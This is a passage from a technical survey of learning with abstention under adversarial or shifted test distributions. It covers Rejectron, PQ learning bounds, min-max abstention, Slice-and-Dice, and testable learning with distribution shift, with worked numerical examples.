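The adversary's knowledge makes no difference here because the proof covers every S that could result from the adversary's choice of test set.

One reviewer asked why the model counts abstentions on a finite set of true test points instead of using the abstention rate on P. The finite set makes the guarantee stronger. An adversary who has seen the true test points could try to provoke abstentions on exactly those points, using an S that leaves out very little of P, and the bound rules this out too.

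The adversary may add points to the training set, as long as their labels are correct. Extra points shrink the version space, but f remains in it. The proof then works as before with the n original training points, provided Λ is larger than the total number of training points.

### How large the bounds are

For the interval example, the bound on mistakes is 5%, but the bound on abstentions is very weak. With d = 2, n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, it is

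(80 · log₂ 2,000 + log₂ 20)/1,000 ≈ 0.88.

So the theorem allows S to leave out 88% of the true test points. Much of this comes from the proof, not the algorithm. Replacing T + 1, which is at most 20 here, by 2/ε = 40 doubles the bound. Counting every set that 20 intervals could produce also loosens the bound, because in this example Rejectron removes at most 19 intervals, each inside one gap. Even if the adversary crowded the 19 gaps with the most true test points, those gaps would contain only about 125 of the 1,000 true test points on average.

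The general bound on abstentions becomes useful with more data. At n = 100,000, with everything else unchanged, it is 1.4%. Lowering ε, the bound on mistakes, from 5% to 1% at the same n raises the abstention bound to 7.0%, because Rejectron may need up to 1/ε functions to describe S, and each additional function increases the number of possible sets that the proof has to cover. The abstention bound is therefore roughly d/(nε), ignoring logarithms.

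The two are balanced when ε is about √(d/n). With

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

both rates are at most ε* with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5%, ε* is about 7.6%. The learner then makes at most 760 mistakes on the 10,000 test points, and at most 760 of the true test points lie outside S. Four times as much data brings ε* down to about 4.0%, and a guarantee of 1% takes around 830,000 training points and as many test points.

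If the adversary changed none of the 10,000 test points, as in ordinary learning, the same random-split argument would give ERM an error rate of at most 0.33% without any abstention. That bound shrinks in proportion to d/n rather than its square root. For some classes, no learner facing arbitrary test points can guarantee better than the square-root rate.

### Future points and sequences of decisions

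The PQ guarantee covers points that the learner has never seen, so its proof needs an additional step. The learner controls its mistakes on the sample from Q, and the proof must show that an S with few mistakes there is unlikely to have many more on Q itself. This step makes the constants worse. For the same d, n and failure probability, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee an abstention rate of at most about 13% on P and an error rate of at most about 26% on Q. The bounds still scale as √(d/n), up to logarithms. In return, the learner can keep using the same S on future inputs, as long as they come from Q.

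*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert. The agent sees what the expert did in a training environment, but gets only a record of the situations the expert encountered in the test environment, without the expert's actions. Dashcam footage from a new city, for instance, shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The agent can stop for good at any moment, as a self-driving car might pull over in a blizzard, instead of abstaining on single points.

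The algorithm, SeqRejectron, first picks a policy that fits all the demonstrations, which takes the place of h. It then picks a set of *validators*, which are other policies that fit the demonstrations. The agent follows the first policy until it reaches a situation in which some validator would act differently, and stops there. Running Rejectron separately for every step would also work, but this analysis requires an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this by checking whole runs at once. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, it needs at most 280 validators, however long the runs are and however many policies the class contains. For a finite class of N deterministic policies and n runs from each environment, the algorithm has bounds on unnecessary stops and on the loss relative to the expert. Up to logarithmic factors,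 both bounds shrink in proportion to √(log N/n), and this rate is the best possible.

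## Lower bounds, noise and the price of abstaining, 2020 to 2021

Against arbitrary test points, Rejectron's rates shrink only as √(d/n), up to logarithms, compared with d/n in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a case in which they proved that no learner can do better, so the slower rate is not specific to their algorithm.

### A hard case for every learner

Their proof uses functions on the whole numbers that give label 1 to exactly d numbers and label 0 to the rest. This class has VC dimension d. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the training distribution P is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 80,000, and the test distribution Q is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 400. The two numbers with label 1 are a random pair from those 400.

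The training data contain about 47 of the first 400 numbers, so the learner has no label for the other 353 or so. If it abstains on all of these, it abstains on 0.44% of P. If it answers 0 instead, it mislabels whichever of the two 1's it has not seen, for an average error rate of 0.44% on Q. Answering 1 would be wrong on nearly all of them. A learner can do slightly better by first checking how many of the two 1's appeared in training, but it can't get the expected sum of its abstention rate on P and its error rate on Q much below 0.4%.

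If the test points had come from P, answering 0 on every unseen number would have been wrong only 0.002% of the time. The same two numbers are 200 times as common under Q as under P.

The range of 400 is √(8dn), which makes the two options equally bad. For general d and n, the argument shows that the expected sum of the abstention rate on P and the mistake rate on Q is at least

½ · √(d/(32n)).

With four times as much training data, the hard range becomes 800 numbers out of 320,000, and the penalty for each option falls from 0.44% to 0.22%. Only labels for the unseen numbers would help, because the argument already allows the learner to know P and Q exactly, so more unlabelled test points would add nothing.

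Rejectron guarantees a mistake rate of ε with an abstention rate of about d/(nε), ignoring logarithms, so their product is about d/n for any ε. Changing the range of Q gives a different point on this trade-off. If Q covers the numbers from 1 to 4,000 instead, answering 0 on the unseen ones is wrong on only 0.044% of Q, but abstaining on them means abstaining on 4.4% of P. To get a mistake rate far below 0.044%, a learner has to abstain on most of the unseen numbers. A mistake rate ten times lower comes with an abstention rate ten times higher, as in Rejectron's guarantee.

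The lower bound leaves some room for improvement. It matches Rejectron's guarantees in how fast the rates fall, but it is much smaller. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, the guarantees for P and Q add up to about 39%, roughly a hundred times the 0.4% in the example. The hard distributions also change with n, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a bound with fixed distributions would be stronger. If P stayed on the same 80,000 numbers, a learner with a few million examples would have seen nearly all of them.

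Not every class is this hard. For thresholds, the disagreement-based learner already does better than the square-root lower bound. The bound does apply to intervals, because an interval can be short enough to contain a single whole number, and the argument then works as it does for d = 1.

The square root also explains why imitation needs so much data when Rejectron is applied step by step, the approach Goel and colleagues analyse. A total tolerance of ε over H steps leaves ε/H per step, and guaranteeing ε/H takes on the order of H²/ε² examples.

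### The test set must be large too

Labelled training data are often harder to get than unlabelled test points, but a developer might have the opposite problem, with a million training points and a small batch to classify. Against an adversary who sees the true test points, the large training set does not make up for the small batch. With n training points and m test points, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the expected sum of the two rates can be forced up to the order of

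√(d/min(m, n)).

Suppose the training set has a million points from a range of eight million numbers, two of which have label 1, and the batch has 100 points. The adversary picks 14 true test points that have label 0 and are not in the training data. It adds one number with label 1 that is also not in the training data, puts six copies of each of these 15 numbers in the batch, and fills the remaining ten places with a number whose label is obvious.

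The copies look suspicious, but the learner can't tell which of the 15 numbers is bad. If it abstains on them all, it gives up 14 of the 100 true test points. If it answers 0, it makes six mistakes, and if it answers 1, it makes 84. With a batch of 10,000, the same strategy uses 141 true test points and 70 copies of each number. Abstaining then gives up 1.4% of the true test points, and answering 0 is wrong on 0.7% of the batch.

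A guarantee of ε against this adversary therefore requires on the order of d/ε² training points and as many test points. If the test points are drawn independently from a fixed Q, the lower bound applies only to the number of training points, and a smaller test sample might be enough.

*Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples* (Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke, 2023) gets past the classical limit with an interactive protocol that uses quantum states instead of ordinary samples. On a task like this one, a classical learner needs at least on the order of d test points, while the number of states the protocol needs grows only as a power of log d. This comparison counts one state as one sample. The protocol also requires a quantum circuit that generates the clean distribution, a classifier that tolerates small shifts, and an adversary with limited computing power.

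### Noisy labels

The results so far assume that one function in the class produces every label. Now suppose that even the best function in the class is wrong on up to a fraction η of both the training and the test distribution. If the two distributions matched, ERM would have an error rate close to η given enough examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with arbitrary test points, the expected sum of the error and abstention rates can be at least √(η/8), or 5% when η = 2%, however many examples the learner has.

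Their construction is even worse for the learner than this bound suggests. In one example, each function gives label 1 to exactly one number. In the training distribution, each number from 1 to 10 has probability 1%, the number 11 has the remaining 90%, and every label is 0. The test points are spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 10, and one of these numbers, chosen at random, has label 1. The target is then wrong on 1% of the training distribution and none of the test distribution, well within the allowance of 2%.

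The learner has no information about which of the ten numbers is the exception. For each number, it can abstain, which adds 1% to its abstention rate on the training distribution, or answer 0, which adds 1% to its expected mistake rate. The two rates add up to 10% whatever it chooses. More data would not help, because the training label of the exceptional number is wrong every time.

Rejectron needs a smaller weight Λ than its usual n + 1 to handle such noise. The usual weight could rule out the target, since h and the target may fit different parts of the noise. A smaller Λ avoids this but lets Rejectron abstain on some training points. With a fraction η of wrong labels, the noise can add up to 2Λη to the mistake rate and 2/Λ to the abstention rate. Setting Λ to 1/√η makes both terms 2√η.

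At η = 2%, each term is 28%, so the guarantee is very weak even with unlimited data. Both terms fall to 2% only if the best function in the class is wrong on at most one training point in 10,000. The learner must also know η in advance to set Λ, which ordinary learning with noisy labels does not require. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) argues that adversarial test sets are interesting mainly in the realizable setting, because otherwise the test labels may be unrelated to the training labels.

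Random noise is much less harmful. In the *Massart model*, noise flips each label with a probability that may differ from point to point but never exceeds some η below 1/2. The correct label is therefore always the more likely one, and the learner can recover it from enough data. Goldwasser and colleagues fit a function to a separate set of N noisy examples, use it to relabel the n training points, and then run Rejectron as if there had been no noise.

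The relabelling has to be right on all n points at once, which makes N enormous. It is of the order of

d · n² / (δ² · (1 − 2η)²),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For d = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 5% and η = 10%, this is about 125 billion examples before constants. The result shows that random noise does not impose a permanent floor on the rates, but nobody could use this method at that scale.

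Rejectron's guarantee still holds with extra correctly labeled training points, even if an adversary chooses them, but a single false label can remove the target from the version space.

### Choosing the region without labels

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version of Rejectron, called URejectron, that chooses the set S without labels. Instead of looking for a function that differs from h on many test points, URejectron looks for two functions in the class that agree on every training point and disagree on as many of the test points still in S as possible. It then removes points from S and stops by the same rules as Rejectron.

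The bound on mistakes follows as before. Any h that fits the training labels agrees with the target on all training points, so h and the target form one of the pairs that URejectron could have chosen. When URejectron stops, h and the target differ on at most εn test points in S. The bound on abstentions is also the same as Rejectron's.

Since S does not depend on the labels, the same S works for every target in the class at once. A hospital could use one set of scans to refer to a doctor for ten classifiers that each detect a different condition, provided all ten targets belong to the class. The method also extends to problems with more than two labels.

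URejectron has the disadvantage of abstaining on some points whose labels are certain. Suppose the class consists of intervals, and 80 test points lie in a gap between two training points that both have label 1. Every interval that fits the training labels covers the whole gap, so Rejectron answers 1 there. URejectron ignores the labels and compares a short interval around the 80 points with the function that is 0 everywhere. These two functions agree on all training points and differ on all 80 test points, so URejectron abstains. It also needs a stronger form of ERM, which searches over pairs of functions, not just single ones.

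### A fixed cost for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, found a way around the square root by changing how they count. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They keep Rejectron's order of moves but return to Chow's penalties, 1 for a mistake and a fixed cost α for an abstention. The loss is the average cost over the test points that the learner actually receives:

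loss = (α · abstentions + mistakes) / n.

With α = 0.1, for example, ten abstentions count as much as one mistake. Unlike the earlier counts, this one also penalizes abstentions on adversarial points.

The learner first fits h with ERM. The target is unknown but lies in the version space, so for any choice of abstentions the learner can compute the highest loss it would incur if any function in that space were the target. *Min-max abstention* (MMA) picks the abstentions that minimize this worst-case loss, using only the training data, the test points and the class.

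In the interval example from the Rejectron discussion, h is 0 everywhere, one gap holds 80 of the 1,000 test points and another holds 30. Suppose ten more gaps hold six each and the rest hold fewer. The target fits inside one gap, so the worst-case number of mistakes is the largest number of points the learner answers in any one gap.

With α = 0.1, MMA first abstains on points in the gap of 80. Each abstention there adds a penalty of 0.1 and lowers the worst case by one mistake, until 30 answered points are left. After that, MMA must abstain on a point in each of the two large gaps to avoid one more mistake, which is still worthwhile at a penalty of 0.2. Once both gaps are down to six answered points, avoiding another mistake would require abstaining in twelve gaps, for a penalty of 1.2, so MMA stops. It has then abstained on 74 points in the first gap and 24 in the second.

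| Rule | Abstentions | Most mistakes possible | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everywhere | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Abstain wherever the label is uncertain | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejectron, ε = 0.05 | 80 | 30 | 38 |
| Rejectron, ε = 0.02 | 110 | 6 | 17 |
| MMA | 98 | 6 | 15.8 |

Rejectron comes close to MMA here with the right ε. MMA doesn't require choosing ε, but it does require a value for α.

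For larger problems, the learner can't check every combination of abstentions, so Kalai and Kanade let it abstain on each point with some probability. Given a set of probabilities, it uses ERM to find the function in the version space that makes the loss highest. As in Rejectron, it gives ERM the test points with flipped labels, but it puts more weight on points it is more likely to answer. It then raises the probability of abstaining where that function disagrees with h, lowers it elsewhere, and searches again. The ellipsoid method, a standard optimization procedure, guides these updates and gets within 1/n of the lowest possible worst-case loss in polynomial time, counting each use of ERM as one step.

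### The loss bound

The proof is short. One option for the learner would be to abstain on exactly the points that the adversary changed. The learner doesn't know which ones these are, but MMA has the lowest worst-case loss of all options, so its worst case is no higher than it would be under this one. Abstaining on the changed points costs α for each. On the unchanged points, the number of mistakes is at most the largest number of true test points on which h differs from another function in the version space. The random-split argument used for Rejectron bounds that number, because the adversary has no influence over the true test points. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

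loss ≤ α · (fraction of points changed) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 2, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5%, the second term is 0.61%. If the adversary changes 10% of the test points and α is 0.1, the loss is at most 1.6%. If the adversary changes nothing, the loss is at most 0.61%, so the learner loses little by preparing for an attack. Rejectron's balanced guarantee for the same n allows mistakes on up to 7.6% of the test points, even on an ordinary test set.

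If the test points come from a distribution Q, the total variation distance |P − Q| takes the place of the fraction changed:

expected loss ≤ α · |P − Q| + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

This version covers only the average loss, because the number of test points outside P's range varies by chance. To classify a future point from Q, the learner can replace one of the old test points with it and rerun MMA.

The distance can exaggerate the difficulty, as it did for the mushrooms. In an example from Kalai and Kanade, P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.5, so with α = 0.1 and the same d and n the bound is 5.6%. But no point is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so h has at most twice its usual error rate on Q, and the learner hardly needs to abstain. A refined bound replaces the distance with the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and multiplies the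 second term by k. With k = 2, the bound is 1.2%.

### Predicting numbers

The same approach works for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Kalai and Kanade treat linear functions, with labels between −1 and 1 and the squared error as the cost of a prediction. The training labels may be noisy, as long as their average at each input is a linear function of the input. The expected loss, measured against that function, is at most

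α · |P − Q| + κ · log n / √n,

where κ is a constant.

Suppose all the training inputs lie along one axis. The data then determine the weight of that feature but not the weight of a second one, so the true value at a test input along the second axis could be anything from −1 to 1. If the learner predicted 0, its squared error could be as large as 1, so abstaining is better when α is small.

Regression differs from classification in two steps. Because of noise, the target may not fit the training labels exactly, so the learner keeps every linear function whose predictions are close to those of h on the training inputs. The learner also can't find the worst of these functions by flipping labels, because a numeric label has no opposite. Maximizing a squared error is intractable in general, but for linear functions it reduces to a quadratic problem with two constraints, which can be solved in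 polynomial time. The linear algorithm is therefore efficient without any assumption about ERM.

### Why this does not contradict the lower bound

The classification bound shrinks in proportion to d/n, although no learner can beat √(d/n) in PQ learning. In the hard case with the numbers from 1 to 400, the distance between P and Q is 0.995. The bound then permits a loss of almost exactly α, which the learner can achieve by abstaining on every test point. PQ learning would also penalize the learner for abstaining on ordinary points, while the cost-based model measures loss only on the test set.

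Kalai and Kanade argue that their model is stronger than PQ learning because their guarantee implies one for PQ learning. Let λ = √(d/n). They build a test sample in which a share λ of the points comes from Q and the rest from P, and they set α to about λ. The mixture is within a distance λ of P, so the expected loss is at most about λ² = d/n, plus another term of order d/n. Abstentions on P and mistakes on Q each enter this loss with a weight of about λ, so dividing by λ bounds their sum by √(d/n), up to logarithms. This matches Rejectron's rate on average. In the other direction, a PQ guarantee gives a loss of α · |P − Q| plus a term of order √(d/n), rather than the faster d/n.

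The cost-based guarantee, however, does not separately limit abstentions on clean points. If an adversary changes 2,000 of 10,000 test points, the bound at α = 0.1 is 2.6%. A learner could meet it by abstaining on 26% of the test set and making no mistakes, even if every abstention fell on a clean point. Rejectron's guarantee limits abstentions to 7.6% of the true test points no matter how many the adversary changes. The cost-based model suits a developer who pays for every abstention, such as a clinic that pays a doctor to read each scan the learner abstains on. Counting errors and abstentions separately is better when an attacker might try to deny service to ordinary users.

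### Who bears the abstentions

Both ways of counting abstentions average over points, so they don't show which people the abstentions fall on. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training distribution P and 30% of the people a system is used on. A learner that abstains on everyone in this group and on nobody else has an abstention rate of 1% on P. Under the cost-based model with α = 0.1, abstaining adds 3% to its loss, the same as if it had spread those abstentions evenly over everyone.

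Abstaining may still be better for the group than answering. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial gender classifiers were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because they had learned mainly from light-skinned ones. Abstaining avoids such errors, but Goldwasser and colleagues also list several ways it can do harm. Developers may use it as a substitute for collecting representative data, it may withhold answers that would have been correct, and it may single out people who would rather stay anonymous. Kalai and Kanade share the last worry, since a person who reviews the abstentions sees specifically the unusual cases. They also warn that abstention should not become an excuse for unrepresentative data.

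A better algorithm can't remove this problem if the training data contain nobody from a group and the class allows either label for its members. That requires labelled examples from the group or stronger assumptions about the target. Such labels aren't always available. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a messaging platform that trains on public messages but also has to classify private ones, which privacy rules may forbid anyone to label.

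A developer can compare abstention rates across groups before deploying the system, because counting abstentions requires no labels, only the inputs and a record of which group each belongs to. How much a difference in rates matters depends on what happens after an abstention. A prompt reading by a doctor may serve a patient better than the classifier would have, but a group that always waits a month for that reading is worse off than everyone else.

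## Computing such a learner efficiently, 2021 to 2026

Rejectron needs a manageable number of examples but may take too long to run. It runs ERM on artificially labelled data, which usually no function in the class fits perfectly. If some halfspace fits all the labels, linear programming finds one quickly, but if none does, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Checking every labelling that halfspaces can produce is also infeasible, because there can be about 5 × 10²³ of them for a thousand points in ten dimensions.

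### Avoiding errors in one direction

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning does not need the full power of ERM. An easier task, *reliable agnostic learning*, is enough. "Agnostic" means that the labelled data can follow any distribution, and no function in the class has to fit them. Call a point a false positive if its label is 0 and the learner's function outputs 1, and a false negative in the opposite case. A *positive reliable learner* must find a function for which

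- the rate of false positives is at most ε;
- the rate of false negatives is at most ε above the lowest rate that any function in the class achieves without false positives.

Suppose the data are the points 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, with label 1 on 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 and label 0 on the rest. ERM over threshold functions picks a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, and its only error is a false positive on 0.8. A positive reliable learner avoids this error by raising the threshold to between 0.8 and 0.9, accepting false negatives on 0.6 and 0.7. A *negative reliable learner* avoids false negatives instead. A class is reliably learnable if both kinds of learner exist and run in polynomial time. A developer can approximate a positive reliable learner by giving extra weight to the examples labelled 0 when training an ordinary classifier.

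Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses reliable learners to decide where to abstain.

1. Fit a classifier c to the labelled training data.
2. Slice the points into those that c labels 0 and those that c labels 1.
3. In the part labelled 0, build an artificial dataset. Half of it consists of training points with their true labels, nearly all of them 0. The other half consists of test points, all with label 1.
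4. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset, and abstain wherever the function it finds outputs 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the remaining test points until the function covers less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or until hardly any are left.

The part that c labels 1 gets the same treatment with the labels reversed.

In the first part, c answers 0, so it would often be wrong if the target gave label 1 to many of the test points there. The target has no false positives on the artificial data, because the training points have the target's labels and the test points all have label 1. The reliable learner must therefore cover nearly as many test points as the target does. Once it covers less than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test points, the target can give label 1 to at most about a fraction ε of them, which also limits c's errors. Abstentions on P stay rare because the functions found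 have so few false positives. With ε = 0.05, the first part takes at most 120 rounds.

Without slicing, the method can fail. One example uses halfspaces in the plane whose boundaries pass through the origin. The training points are u and −u, and the test points also include v and −v, whose labels the training data do not determine. The learner should abstain only on v and −v. But every line through the origin separates a point from its opposite, so no such line has v and −v on one side and u and −u on the other. After slicing, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate these two points.

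There is also a reduction in the other direction, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. A positive reliable learner can run a PQ learner with the examples labelled 0 as the training set and the examples labelled 1, with their labels removed, as the test set. It then outputs 1 wherever the PQ learner answers 1 or abstains. In the example with ten points, the training set is 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.8, all with label 0. The labels of 0.6 and 0.7 must then be 0, while those of 0.9 and 1.0 are uncertain. If the PQ learner abstains on those two, the result is the same function that the positive reliable learner found. In general, few abstentions on the training distribution mean few false positives, and few mistakes on the test distribution mean few avoidable false negatives.

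### Which classes are easy

Parity functions show that PQ learning can be easier than learning with noisy labels. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set are 1. If 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then their bitwise sum, 101, must have label 1. The learner labels every point that is a bitwise sum of training points and abstains on the others, so it never makes a mistake. With d bits, at most d of any n + 1 points are not sums of the others, so by exchangeability the chance of abstaining on a new point from P is at most d/(n + 1). For 100 bits and 9,999 training points, this bound is 1%. The method fails if an adversary can falsify some of the labels, and several cryptographic systems depend on the assumption that learning parities from noisy labels is hard.

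Kalai and Kanade explain why PQ learning is much harder than ordinary learning for conjunctions. A conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in some set are 1. A simple method learns it from clean labels by starting with all the bits and dropping any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. A *DNF formula* outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. If it consists of ten conjunctions, each outputs 0 wherever the formula does, and at least one outputs 1 on a tenth or more of the points where the formula outputs 1. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions would find one that is about as good. Such a conjunction predicts the formula's output only slightly better than guessing, but boosting, a standard way to combine many weak classifiers, would turn such conjunctions into an accurate classifier for the formula. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would therefore solve the problem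 of learning DNF formulas, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1984 and which specialists still described as open in May 2026.

### Abstaining on the whole test set

This hardness applies to learners that must work for any training distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume a particular one, such as a standard Gaussian, but leave the test distribution Q arbitrary. In testable learning with distribution shift, or *TDS learning*, the learner either abstains on the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier that never abstains. According to Blanchard and colleagues, TDS learning makes one decision for the whole set because this might be easier to do efficiently than deciding separately for every point.

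The learner must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *soundness*: if it accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of Q;
- *completeness*: if Q equals P, it accepts.

A hospital could use such a learner to check whether a skin cancer classifier trained elsewhere is safe for its own patients, without labelling any of its own images. The hospital can't measure the classifier's error without labels, so the learner tests only for differences between P and Q that could make its classifier fail. Testing whether Q equals P is impractical because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, d.

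For halfspaces under a Gaussian, the simplest case is a boundary through the origin, where the training data determine the boundary's direction almost exactly and only points very close to the boundary are uncertain. With 100 coordinates, a typical point lies about 10 from the origin. If the estimated direction is off by at most 0.001, a typical point is uncertain only within about 0.01 of the boundary, where 0.8% of Gaussian points fall. The learner counts the test points in the uncertain region and accepts if there are few. If it instead abstained on only those points, it would be a PQ learner that does not need to see the test set.

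A boundary far from the origin is harder. If it lies five standard deviations out, only one Gaussian point in 3.5 million falls beyond it, so 100,000 training points will very probably all have label 0 and give the learner no information about the boundary's direction. Answering 0 everywhere is safe on ordinary data, but an adversary can place the whole test set beyond the boundary. The learner therefore has to check that the test points do not extend too far in any direction, including the unknown direction of the boundary.

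It does this with *moments*, the averages of products of coordinates. If all moments of degree up to 4 match those of a Gaussian, the average fourth power of the distance in every direction is 3, the Gaussian value. At most 3/5⁴, or 0.48%, of the test points can then lie more than 5 units out in any given direction. For 100 coordinates, this takes about 4.6 million averages, which together cover infinitely many directions.

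The full algorithm uses the first test if the training data contain both labels and the moment test if they contain only one. A smaller ε requires higher moments, and the running time is d^O(log(1/ε)), which grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, show that this running time is close to the best possible for *statistical query* algorithms, which use data only through averages. A test distribution can look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, and match the Gaussian's low moments even there, while placing too many points far out in that direction. No polynomial-time algorithm of this type can handle a single general halfspace unless both labels are reasonably common in the training data.

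TDS learning can also be much harder than ordinary learning. For convex sets under a Gaussian, known ordinary learners take time exponential in roughly √d, while Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

### Tolerating small shifts

Completeness guarantees acceptance only if Q equals P exactly, and a trivial difference can make the moment test fail. Suppose an adversary replaces one of 10,000 test points with a point whose first coordinate is 20. That point adds 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to a fourth moment that should be 3. The learner would then abstain on the whole test set, including 9,999 false abstentions, although the injected point could have caused at most one mistake.

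In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan fix this in two steps. They first replace the moment-matching requirement with a weaker one: for every polynomial p up to a certain degree, the average of p² over the test points must be at most a fixed multiple of its average under P. The test average can therefore be far smaller than the average under P, or moderately larger.

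If some polynomial p exceeds the limit, the algorithm looks for a cutoff that p² exceeds far more often on test points than on points from P. The learner abstains on all points where p² is above the cutoff and checks the remaining points again. If many injections have a first coordinate of 20, the learner might abstain on everything beyond 6 in that coordinate, where only about two Gaussian points in a billion fall. The algorithm can find the worst polynomial efficiently by solving a quadratic optimization problem, so it does not have to search through the class of functions.

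The resulting abstention rate on P is at most

α · |P − Q| + ε/2,

where the developer chooses α, and the limit on the average of p² is 200/α times its average under P. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.02 and a distance of 0.4, the learner abstains on at most 3% of P. A smaller α means fewer abstentions but a looser limit.

The limit on p² controls mistakes through *sandwiching polynomials*. Suppose the target lies everywhere between two low-degree polynomials, and the square of the gap between them is small on average under P. The learner fits its own polynomial to the training labels and uses the sign of that polynomial as its prediction. The differences between these three polynomials are also polynomials, so if their squares are small on average under P, they are also fairly small on the test points where the learner answers. The learner's polynomial is therefore close to the target on those points,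 so its sign is rarely wrong.

For several standard classes, this gave the first PQ learners that run in time polynomial in d for a fixed ε. Earlier methods took time exponential in some power of d, even for halfspaces under a Gaussian. With clean labels, the guarantee also holds when an adversary replaces individual test points, as in Rejectron's model. The table compares running times for the two kinds of abstention.

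| Class | Training distribution | Abstaining on the whole test set | Abstaining on single points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, clean labels | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

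The Õ notation omits logarithmic factors. In the third row, abstaining on single points takes longer because the looser limit on p² requires polynomials that fit more closely.

A PQ learner also gives a *tolerant* TDS learner, which must accept whenever |P − Q| is at most some θ. The TDS learner abstains on the whole test set if the PQ learner's abstention rate there exceeds its rate on P by more than θ plus a margin for estimation error. Otherwise it answers on every test point. If the PQ learner's two rates are 2% each, θ is 5% and the margin is 1%, the classifier is wrong on at most 10% of Q.

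With noisy labels, abstaining on the whole test set allows a better guarantee than PQ learning. Let λ be the lowest sum of training and test error rates that any function in the class achieves. The square-root lower bound for noisy labels prevents PQ learning from achieving rates better than order √λ, but Goel, Shetty and colleagues obtain a tolerant TDS learner with error O(λ) + 2θ + ε.

All of these guarantees depend on the training distribution having a known, regular form. Photographs and emails are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution, and Goel, Shetty and colleagues leave open whether weaker assumptions would suffice.

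*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead relaxes the condition on the functions. Its PQ learner requires only the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. The algorithm checks polynomial averages separately on the points its classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0, much like the slicing step in Slice-and-Dice. For DNF formulas with s conjunctions on uniformly random bits and a constant error rate, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s), which is close to that of ordinary learning. This does not conflict with the hardness of conjunctions, which concerns arbitrary training distributions.

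For predicting numbers, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS learners for simple classes of neural networks. If the training distribution is bounded, these learners run as fast as the best known methods for learning without distribution shift.

### From whole test sets to single points

A PQ learner easily yields a TDS learner. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any TDS learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner for the same class, using only polynomially more time and data. This is surprising because a TDS learner abstains on either all the test points or none, which does not reveal which of them are strange.

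If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its classifier and never abstain. If the TDS learner often rejects samples from Q, it can distinguish them from samples from P, which it usually accepts. Suppose it accepts 99% of the time when all 1,000 test points come from P, and 49% of the time when they all come from Q. Replace the points from P with points from Q one at a time. The acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 percentage points or more. Fixing the other 999 points at suitable values and varying only that one gives a test that accepts a single point from P very slightly more often than one from Q.

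One such test is nearly useless, but the results of many add up, just as many tosses can reveal that a coin is slightly biased. The algorithm arranges the tests in levels and groups points by how many tests they have passed so far. It then handles each group according to its contents.

- If points from P rarely reach the group, the learner abstains on it.
- If points from Q rarely reach it, the learner can answer anything, because mistakes there hardly count.
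- If the TDS learner accepts when run on this group alone, the PQ learner uses its classifier for the group.
- Otherwise, the TDS learner's abstention supplies a new weak test, which sends the points on to the next level.

At the last level, the points that passed at least half of their tests come mostly from P. The learner answers on these points and abstains on the others. The construction needs on the order of m² · log(1/ε) levels for a TDS learner that uses m samples. That is millions of levels for m = 1,000, so the construction matters more for theory than for practice.

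Standard boosting would not work here, because it changes the weights of the points instead of dividing them into groups. Even if the TDS learner accepted a reweighted test distribution, its classifier could be wrong on much of Q. When the points are in separate groups, a low error rate in each group guarantees a low error rate overall.

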